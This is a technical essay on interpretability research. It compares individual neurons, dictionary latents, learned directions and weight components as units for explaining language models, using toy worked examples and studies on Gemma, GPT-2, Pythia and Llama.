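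Neuron graphs could still be useful. Gemma 3 27B starts to produce distressed text when users repeatedly reject its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph and a language model's judgement to choose 41 related neurons, then multiplied their output vectors by −4. The share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

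### Word pairs, "red" and early layers

Transcoders clearly do better than neurons on some concepts, so they add more than copies of neurons would. The best evidence comes from common word pairs, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the single neuron and the single transcoder latent that best separated texts with the pair from texts with only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

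The neurons still contained information about the pairs. A classifier using eight neurons reached an AUC of at least 0.98 in each of the six layers, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for one neuron. The model may represent a word pair through several neurons together, whose activity a latent can summarise, or it may never use the pair as a separate quantity. The test cannot distinguish between these two cases.

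On 113 broader classification tasks, including sentiment and toxic language, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best latent in every model tested. The word pairs make this result less impressive, because a unit can help separate two sets of texts without representing the difference between them.

The advantage on word pairs also depended on the type of dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several widths at once and 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder. The match rate for neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many small MLPs per layer and uses only some of them for each token. Such models have far more neurons, so each neuron may specialise more.

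Another example resembles the case critics of neurons have in mind. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, but none stands for red alone. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "red". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". One latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.73 with the first neuron's output vector, and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors. If the model uses that combination to produce its answer, the latent is a better unit than any of the neurons.

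However, this is only one prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence weak. For the three mixed neurons, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer had only features that copied them. A dictionary can separate meanings that neurons combine, but this does not happen reliably across dictionaries.

The neurons' success also depends on looking only at their strongest activations. A language model matched text excerpts to the units they activated about as accurately for neurons as for latents when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations. When the excerpts came from the full range of activations, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons. A description based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore miss much of its other activity.

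### A language model with known neuron vectors

Nobody has a list of the correct units in Gemma or Llama to compare with a dictionary. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model meant to provide such a list. They trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories, zeroing all but the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. Each MLP output is therefore the sum of eight known vectors.

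They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, so either dictionary could have represented the neurons' output vectors exactly. They matched each output vector to the latent with the most similar decoder direction and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465, while random directions would score roughly 0.23. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with two other training methods.

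The dictionary's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, so a dictionary can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly without recovering the vectors that the layer adds together. The problem also occurs outside sparse dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second gated MLP, with the same form and width, to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B. Only 73% of the original neurons had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold, and only 28% did when the copy had half as many neurons. If a neuron has no matching latent, the training method may have failed to find that neuron.

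Korznikov and colleagues call the neurons an "operational ground truth", partly because the layer's output is exactly a sum of their vectors. But the same is true of every MLP, only with more terms in the sum, so this property doesn't show that neurons are the right units. Suppose two neurons with perpendicular output vectors always fire together in equal amounts. One latent could replace both without losing anything, but its cosine with each vector would be 0.71. It would count as an imperfect copy under the test, even though the sum might be the quantity that later layers use.

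Their other reason is that the neurons are easy to interpret. A language model's descriptions of the neurons predicted their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss. As the experiments on random transformers showed, such scores do not establish that a network uses a unit. Interventions are better evidence. On a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to do, they set a neuron associated with hunger to −5 times its normal value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs rose. This result supports treating that neuron as a unit, but the comparison of dictionaries relies on all 8,192 neurons.

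The testbed can therefore show whether a dictionary recovers the steps that a layer's weights define. But treating those steps as the correct units assumes part of what is in dispute. The assumption is more plausible here than elsewhere because the design forces neurons to specialise, but the same design makes it risky to extend the results to ordinary models. A sparse design also does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that pruning can produce misleading circuits even in models trained to have very few connections.

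Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer. About 80% of the average activity associated with each sparse neuron fell on roughly 20 neurons of the smaller network, and each of those was associated with about 150 sparse neurons. One combined signals related to body parts, verbs, time expressions and the word "again". These measurements are correlations, so they do not prove that the smaller network computes with the 8,192 sparse neurons. But if the sparse neurons are the ground truth for both networks, the smaller network's neurons are the wrong units for describing it, even though they are as much a part of it as the sparse neurons are of the sparse layer.

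## Why a native unit need not be a causal variable

Suppose a shop's software stores the sum and difference of two products' prices. It prints the first product's price by adding these two numbers and halving the result. Both stored numbers are real variables of the program. But if someone sets the sum to zero, the printed price depends on the second product's price, which normally has no effect on it.

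A causal variable is a quantity in a correct explanation of a model's behaviour, and changing it has the effects the explanation predicts. A neuron's activation is a variable of the forward pass, but that alone doesn't make it a causal variable. Critics of native units suspect that many neurons' activations are not causal variables.

### Two neurons that share two quantities

Take a layer with two neurons that both receive the quantities u and v:

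h₁ = ReLU(u + v)
h₂ = ReLU(u − v)
output = (h₁ + h₂)/2

When u is larger than |v|, both neurons are active, the v terms cancel, and the output is exactly u. The correct explanation of the output on these inputs therefore needs only u. The neurons pass the symmetry test, but neither equals u.

The table shows what several edits do when u is 3. The mean of h₁ over the two inputs is also 3.

| Edit | Hidden values and output, v = 1 | Hidden values and output, v = −1 |
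|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2), output 3 | (2, 4), output 3 |
| Set h₁ to zero | (0, 2), output 1 | (0, 4), output 2 |
| Set h₁ to its mean | (3, 2), output 2.5 | (3, 4), output 3.5 |
| Raise u to 5 by adding (2, 2) | (6, 4), output 5 | (4, 6), output 5 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | (1, −1), output 0 | (−1, 1), output 0 |

The intact output is 3 in both cases, but ablating h₁ makes the output depend on v, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses v to produce its answer. Setting h₁ to its mean instead of zero makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

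Moving along the direction (1, 1), which adds the same amount to both neurons, has exactly the effect the explanation predicts. It also produces a normal state, since the layer computes (6, 4) when u is 5 and v is 1. Removing the direction subtracts (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1), which is not a normal state because a ReLU cannot output −1. The intact network outputs 0.5 when u is 0 and v is 1, so the output of 0 after removal is wrong for u = 0, though it seems right. Deleting a direction can therefore be a poor test of what it does, even when a researcher has found the right one.

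Defenders of neurons can answer that everything in the table is true. Zeroing h₁ does change the output from 3 to 1, and the network can be explained completely in terms of neurons. h₁ computes u + v, h₂ computes u − v, and the output weights show that adding them cancels v. It is a mistake to infer which quantities matter from the ablation of one neuron. The neurons' axes also matter once u is smaller than |v|. With u = 1 and v = 3, the hidden values are (4, 0) and the output is 2, so the output depends on v and the simple explanation fails. Which variables are causal therefore depends partly on the inputs a researcher wants to explain.

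### Superposition as the general case

In the example, rotating the axes would give u and v their own axes, because there are as many neurons as quantities. In superposition there are more features than neurons, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

Suppose two neurons represent three features, of which usually only one is present. Feature A produces the activation (1, 0), B produces (0, 1), and C produces (1, 1). A later layer can tell them apart with three neurons of its own:

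A: ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
B: ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
C: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

If a researcher ablates the first neuron while C is present, the activation changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which switches off the later neuron for C and switches on the one for B. The resulting change in the model's answer is therefore the effect of replacing C with B.

More generally, if an activation vector is Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ, then neuron i has the activation

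aᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼᵢ

where dⱼᵢ is the i-th coordinate of feature j's direction. Ablating the neuron removes part of every active feature that has a nonzero coordinate there. It removes a whole feature only if that feature lies along the neuron's own axis.

Superposition also makes it unreliable to ablate a feature by removing a fixed direction. Removing C's direction, (1, 1), when only A is present changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), even though the activation contained no C. Ablating C properly requires an estimate of how much C the activation contains, which a dictionary's encoder provides. This is the best theoretical reason to prefer latents. How far it applies to real models depends on how many of their neurons are mixed in this way, and Cammarata believes that few are.

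### Causal abstraction and alignment search

Researchers can test directly for variables that lie along rotated directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complex system. For the description to be correct, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the system.

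The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base but sets one part of it to the value that part has on the source, then does the same to the matching variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees to give two hidden values, h₁ and h₂. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1).

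The obvious algorithm stores p and q separately, then combines them. If it processes (0, 1) but takes p from (1, 1), its answer changes to "true". Giving h₁ its value from (1, 1) should also change the network's answer to "true", but the sum is then only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If the researcher first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q, and every swap has the predicted effect.

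This is weaker evidence against neurons than it may seem. The hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so its axes fail the symmetry test and a defender of neurons would not expect them to mean anything. The ReLU example is stronger evidence because its axes are privileged and still don't match the variable.

In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds one by gradient descent. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the rotation until swaps along the chosen directions have the effects that the algorithm predicts. For a single direction d of length 1, the swap is

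x′ = x + (d·x_source − d·x)·d

Swapping along a direction adds a multiple of one vector to the true activation, as ablating a latent does when the reconstruction error is kept. The size of the multiple comes from a second input, the source, instead of an encoder. In the ReLU example, suppose the base has u = 3 and v = 1, which gives hidden values (4, 2), and the source has u = 5 and v = −2, which gives (3, 7). Swapping along (1, 1) changes the base's hidden values to (6, 4), so the output becomes 5, the source's value of u, while v stays at 1.

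Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, written as (w = x) = (y = z). They found directions for the two intermediate comparisons with 100% accuracy. These comparisons did not break down further into representations of the individual objects, so the network seems to compute the two relations and then compare them. On both tasks in the study, the learned directions did at least as well as the best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search.

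The second task shows that even a perfect score can be misleading. A pretrained language model judged whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, as "mammal" follows from "dog". The search again reached 100% for a variable that represents the relation between the two words, but this apparent variable turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the test alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

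The method also requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions each variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) makes this number a learned parameter of the search and applies the method to the language model Alpaca.

### Directions that open unused pathways

The first counter-reply is that a search may find directions that control the model without being variables it uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this in a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

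hidden values = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

In an example from Makelov and colleagues with three hidden neurons, the third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it is always zero, although it would affect the output if it were active.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if the direction carried x. But the swap produced this output by using the variation in the first neuron to switch on the second. The third neuron, which normally determines the output, did not change.

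Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. In this task, some heads steer attention away from the repeated name partly by signalling its position, while the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction for this position signal in that MLP's hidden values and in the residual stream after the layer. They then swapped activations between sentences in which the names appear in opposite orders. A reduction of 100% in the table means that, on average, the model no longer scores the right name above the wrong one, and higher values mean that it scores the wrong one higher.

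| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name mover heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

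An MLP layer in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 hidden values into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Most of the effect of the direction found in the MLP depended on these dimensions. Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. After the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, it was still possible to find a direction with an even larger effect, which suggests that the direction does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

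Many MLP layers probably contain hidden directions that seem to control a signal when their values are swapped, even if the MLP normally has no part in it. When an earlier component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, the MLPs in between also receive it, so some direction in their hidden values will vary with it. Another hidden direction can write the same signal back to the stream. Adding these two directions gives one that seems to control the signal when swapped.

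The residual-stream direction is much more convincing. Its effect survives removing the part that has no influence on the name movers' queries, and it has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. This strengthens the case against native units, because the best-supported variable in the study is a direction in a space with no privileged axes. But the search may have exaggerated the direction's effect, because swapping it flipped more answers than swapping the whole residual stream at that position.

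Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They apply the test to the toy network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. With output weights (0, 2, 1), part of the neuron's axis, (0, 0, 1), has no effect on the output. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along what is left raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. On this calculation, the test would wrongly reject the neuron.

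The result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. This removes the loss entirely, giving hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. But the illusory direction then passes the test as well. Because the network has only one output, only one direction affects it, and removing the ignored part turns both vectors into that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is sound. This problem does not arise in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

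Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, and point out that a percentage reduction in preference can be large when the original preference was tiny. This is true in general, but GPT-2 typically gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, so halving the gap in logits is a substantial change. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on that same pair, so a direction that simply makes the model give the other answer would pass.

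Both sides agree about what the swaps do but disagree about whether a pathway that no input ever uses belongs in an explanation of the model. For explaining how a model handles real inputs, it seems reasonable to leave such pathways out and to distrust a swap that creates a state the model never enters. In the toy network, the second neuron is zero on every input, so the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs. Ablating a neuron can also create a state the model never enters, so native units are also subject to the kind of illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe. In the ReLU example, h₁ is never zero when u exceeds |v|, and setting it to zero breaks a cancellation and gives v an influence it did not have.

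Their argument also relies on larger native units. They acknowledge that the hidden MLP direction might be one of two that both carry the position signal and normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely, partly because they take heads and MLP layers to be meaningful boundaries within the model. In the toy network, rotating the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one. If researchers could mix the activations of heads and MLPs just as freely, the claim that the MLP direction is illusory would be much harder to defend.

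Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that individual heads may be too small a unit for the position signal. A learned direction in the output of layer 8's attention block flipped about 48% of answers to the ones the algorithm predicted, and one in the residual stream just after that layer flipped about 70%. Directions learned in single heads of that layer flipped none, and even the two most important heads together flipped less than 20%. The signal is therefore probably spread over several heads. But this measure counts only flipped answers, so a head that shifts the logits without reversing the model's preference also scores zero.

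### What an unrestricted search can find

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but causal abstraction itself has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a limit, almost any algorithm can count as a description of almost any network that performs the same task.

Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
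2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, there is always a reversible map from the network's activations to new coordinates that behave like the algorithm's variables. Each input produces a unique activation, so the map can work like a lookup table. When a swap creates a new combination of coordinates, the map can send it back to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, but only because the map was chosen to produce those answers.

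Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps by comparing three kinds. The simplest assigned whole neurons to variables, the next allowed rotations, and the most powerful used a nonlinear, reversible neural network. On the task of comparing two pairs, whole neurons generally did worst. Rotations worked well in early layers but much less well in the third. The nonlinear maps were almost perfect in every layer for the algorithms that compute the pairs' equality, and they exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

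Results were similar for Pythia language models on the indirect object task. The nonlinear maps scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations scored close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task.

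This gives defenders of native units a good argument. A search restricted to whole neurons has little freedom, so a variable that fits them is harder to dismiss as a product of the map. A researcher can still search through hundreds of thousands of neurons for one that happens to fit, but cannot change what each one computes. Sparse autoencoders have a different protection, since their training doesn't use the algorithm the researcher later wants to test. But restricting the search guards only against finding variables that aren't there. A search limited to single neurons will miss a real variable that is spread over several, as u is in the ReLU example.

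Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, the maps scored poorly. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions they found in GPT-2 on new names, objects and sentence templates. The residual-stream direction still worked, but so did the suspicious MLP direction to some extent, so passing this test is not enough either. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only together with an assumption about how a model stores information. They find the success of rotations intuitively persuasive, but say they cannot formally justify preferring them.

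### Why this does not vindicate latents

Even if causal variables can lie along combinations of neurons, a sparse autoencoder may not find them, and the ReLU example shows how it can fail. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the example's hidden values exactly whenever u exceeds |v|. One has a latent along each neuron's axis, and the other has a latent along (1, 1), which measures u, plus one latent for each sign of v. The older training objective penalises the sum of the latent values, with every decoder direction scaled to length 1.

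| Input | Penalty with one latent per neuron | Penalty with latents for u and v |
|---|---|---|
| u = 3, v = 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4.2 + 1.4 = 5.7 |
| u = 3, v = 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4.2 + 2.8 = 7.1 |

Training would favour the dictionary that contains u in the first case and the one that copies the neurons in the second. The choice depends on the usual size of v, which has no effect on the output.

To measure this kind of failure in a real model, one needs to know which variables the dictionary should have found. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such a standard for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name the model should give, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Earlier work on the circuit had shown that these matter. For each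 value of an attribute they computed a vector, for example

vector for "the answer is John" = average activation when the answer is John − average activation overall

A head's activation on any sentence in the dataset is approximately its overall average plus three vectors, one per attribute. To change the answer from John to Mary, a researcher subtracts one vector and adds another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report in a preprint that edits using these "supervised dictionaries" led to the same prediction as swapping in the real activations in more than 80% of cases.

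The researchers then tried to make the same edits with sparse autoencoders. They used a greedy search to choose which latents to remove and add for each sentence, so that the test would not penalize dictionaries that divide the information differently. Standard autoencoders trained on sentences from the task reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but were clearly worse at changing one attribute at a time. Standard autoencoders trained on general text did worse still. In the preprint, those trained on general text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and did about as well as task-trained autoencoders whose decoder directions were random and fixed.

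Newer designs did much better. Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionaries when the search could change only two latents, and TopK autoencoders came even closer. These results reverse the preprint's more negative conclusion and show that an unsupervised method can recover useful directions. But the successful autoencoders had been trained on sentences from the task, and the TopK ones had exactly three active latents per activation, to match the three attributes. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know which sentences to use or how many variables to expect.

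The preprint also describes a variable that dictionaries largely missed. In the queries of one name mover head, removing either the correct name or the repeated name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The autoencoders consistently learned latents for the correct names but few for the repeated ones. The supervised vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers weakened the vectors for the correct names, more latents for repeated names appeared. The training objective had favoured the larger signal, although both had about the same effect on the model's output.

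These results compare latents with supervised directions rather than neurons, because the circuit consists of attention heads. They also depend on attributes that people chose, and the model might use others. Within those limits, the results support the claim that a model's variables can be directions, but they also give researchers reason to check whether any particular latent is one of those variables.

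### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition offers a third candidate unit. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original. The goal is a set in which only a few components are needed on any one input. Researchers first tried it in 2025 on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

In the ReLU example, the weights that lead from u and v to the two neurons form a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). One can write it as a sum of two components:

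| | Input to h₁ | Input to h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Component for u | u | u |
| Component for v | v | −v |
| Original network | u + v | u − v |

With u = 3 and v = 1, removing the component for v sets both neurons to 3, so the output stays at 3, correctly showing that it does not depend on v. Removing the component for u leaves hidden values of (1, 0) and an output of 0.5, just as if u had been 0. Because this edit comes before the ReLU, it cannot produce the impossible hidden value of −1 that resulted from removing the direction (1, 1).

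One could also divide the same matrix by neuron, with one component per row. That division is just as exact, but on these inputs it needs both components to produce the right output, while the division into u and v needs only the component for u. A method that minimises the number of components needed would therefore choose u and v over the neurons.

Components of this kind are closer to the network than latents are, because they are parts of its own weights and add up to those weights with no reconstruction error. But the architecture doesn't determine how to divide the weights, so an optimisation has to find the division. The result could therefore depend on the objective, the random seed and the data, as a dictionary's latents do.

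## Whether neurons in language models have one job each

The ReLU example, in which two neurons share two quantities, shows that a neuron can mix unrelated things. How much this counts against neurons as units depends on how often real neurons do it, and for years the evidence suggested that most did. The cat and car neuron was the famous case in image models. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied language models with sparse probes, which are classifiers that can read only a few neurons. In the early layers of Pythia models, recognising a phrase often took several neurons that each also responded to other things, although some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to only one feature, such as French text. Also in 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only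 about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

Three studies from October and November 2026 reach almost the opposite conclusion, but "one job" can mean several things. A neuron is describable if a short description predicts when it fires and what it then does. It has one meaning if that description names a single thing rather than a list of unrelated things. It is a causal variable if changing its activation has the effects that a correct explanation of the model predicts.

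A neuron can meet one of these standards and fail another. A neuron with two meanings could still have an accurate description, such as "fires on Welsh place names and on tax forms". In the ReLU example, "u + v" describes the neuron h₁ exactly, but ablating h₁ makes the output appear to depend on v even though it doesn't.

### The V shape and recursive generalisation

Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, the pointed outline that cat faces and the fronts of cars share. The neuron also fires on fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These images are a reasonable test because we would expect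 a V-shape detector, but not a cat-and-car detector, to respond to a pool table.

In a revision of 30 October, reported in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This describes the neuron better than before, but whether it has one meaning or two depends on whether one counts shapes or objects. The images also show only when the neuron fires, not whether later layers use it as evidence of a V, a cat or a car.

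The 2020 article *Zoom In* showed a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The usual interpretation was that the network stored the car in an unusual combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron responds to that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same shape. Superposition is a claim about use as well as storage, so a combination that no later neuron responds to is not a hidden feature.

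Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron comes to detect more related things as training goes on. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. When decoded, the strings contained words with "pr" in them.

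Superposition and generalisation predict different outcomes in a network with too few neurons. If superposition is correct, unrelated things should share neurons, because they rarely occur at the same time and so rarely interfere. If generalisation is correct, each neuron should cover a broader category. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader categories. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars.

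The original InceptionV1 image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After Cammarata applied architectural improvements that others had since introduced, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The model's size and training data stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original neurons were hard to interpret. This is good evidence about one family of image models, though it depends on human judgements of what is easy to interpret. Claims about language models need separate evidence.

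### Counting jobs in language models

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

According to the essay, these figures change with the depth of the layer, the threshold for counting weak activations, and what the researcher regards as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires strongly on the ship and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. Tools can also make a neuron's jobs look less related than they are. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it analysed only the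 preceding text. In small samples studied more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

The 2023 results can be compared directly with newer ones for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points. The model's weights have not changed since the OpenAI project, so the rise from 1.7% is due entirely to better tools and a different criterion, though nobody has measured how much each contributed. The earlier project scored how well automatic descriptions predicted activations, which is a stricter test than asking whether a neuron has one main meaning.

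Neel Nanda finds the criterion too loose, according to IBTimes UK. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Counting a chain of related uses as one job is too loose, because the job can then include uses that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that each new use of a neuron corresponds to a direction 30 degrees from that of the use it grew out of. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.87, high enough to call them related. But after three such turns the same way in one plane, the last direction is at right angles to the first, and their cosine is zero. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are already close to unrelated.

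Cammarata argues that how many things share a neuron matters less than why they share it. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe neurons, because uses that grew out of one another during training are much easier to guess than arbitrary mixtures. It helps less with ablation. A researcher who switches off the "iy" neuron to study spelling also removes its contribution to texts about home repairs, however naturally the two uses became connected. The audits support the claim that most neurons can be described, but they support the claim of one meaning per neuron only if related uses count as one meaning.

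### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas most arguments about polysemantic neurons concern the inputs that make it fire. A neuron can only add varying amounts of its fixed vector w, so what it contributes may be much less varied than what it responds to.

To read a neuron's vector, they use a technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *No Space Like J-Space* describes as measuring the average effect of changes in the residual stream on the model's later outputs. For each token t in the vocabulary, a researcher takes the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the residual stream and averages it over many contexts. The result is a vector jₜ for that token at that layer. The neuron's typical effect on the token is then

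effect on logit of t ≈ aᵢ·(wᵢ·jₜ)

This is the first-order approximation that Guo and colleagues used for ablation, but with the opposite sign and an average gradient instead of the gradient on one prompt. The tokens with the largest effects suggest what the neuron contributes.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 fires on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks thoroughly polysemantic from its inputs, and an automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention the name John, but its output promotes "John" in both cases. When its gate is open, its activations are always negative, so it adds the negative of its output vector w. Someone who read w without checking the sign of the activations would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

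Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence so far against the critics' claim that ablating one neuron damages several patterns at once. If the John neuron is ablated on the Gospel question, the model loses a push towards "John", but losing the neuron's other use does no harm because the question doesn't involve passwords. But the 1% is a share of sampled cases, and a neuron that contributes one concept in each case may still contribute to different computations in different cases.

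The J-lens also captures some effects poorly. It expresses everything in vocabulary tokens, so it suits a neuron that promotes a name better than one whose output mainly influences where an attention head attends. It also averages over contexts, so a vector that raises a logit by 1 in half of them and lowers it by 1 in the other half has an average effect of zero. *No Space Like J-Space* reports that removing everything expressible as a combination of a few J-lens vectors impaired internal reasoning and tasks such as translation, but left most of the model's capabilities intact. Much of the computation must therefore take place in parts of the activation that the lens reads poorly, and a low rate of mixed readings is less informative about neurons that write to those parts.

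In the same study, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This answers another objection to neurons, that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer. A researcher can therefore compare a neuron in layer 12 with one in layer 20 by the vectors they write. If the residual stream uses roughly fixed directions, a latent's decoder direction should also keep its meaning in other layers, so latents would share this advantage.

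Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are more mixed. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a hypothetical example, the neurons involved in recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel might represent the New Testament, the names of apostles and "John". They conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

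This is evidence that individual neurons can be described, but also evidence against any one of them being the variable for the fact. A researcher who ablated only the John neuron might see no change in the answer and conclude that the neuron played no part, when several other paths had been enough to produce "John" without it. Defenders of latents would also expect facts to be distributed over neurons, since a latent in the residual stream can measure the total that several neurons have written. But the readability of the individual neurons doesn't show whether the model ever uses that total as a single quantity.

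### Strong activations and modes

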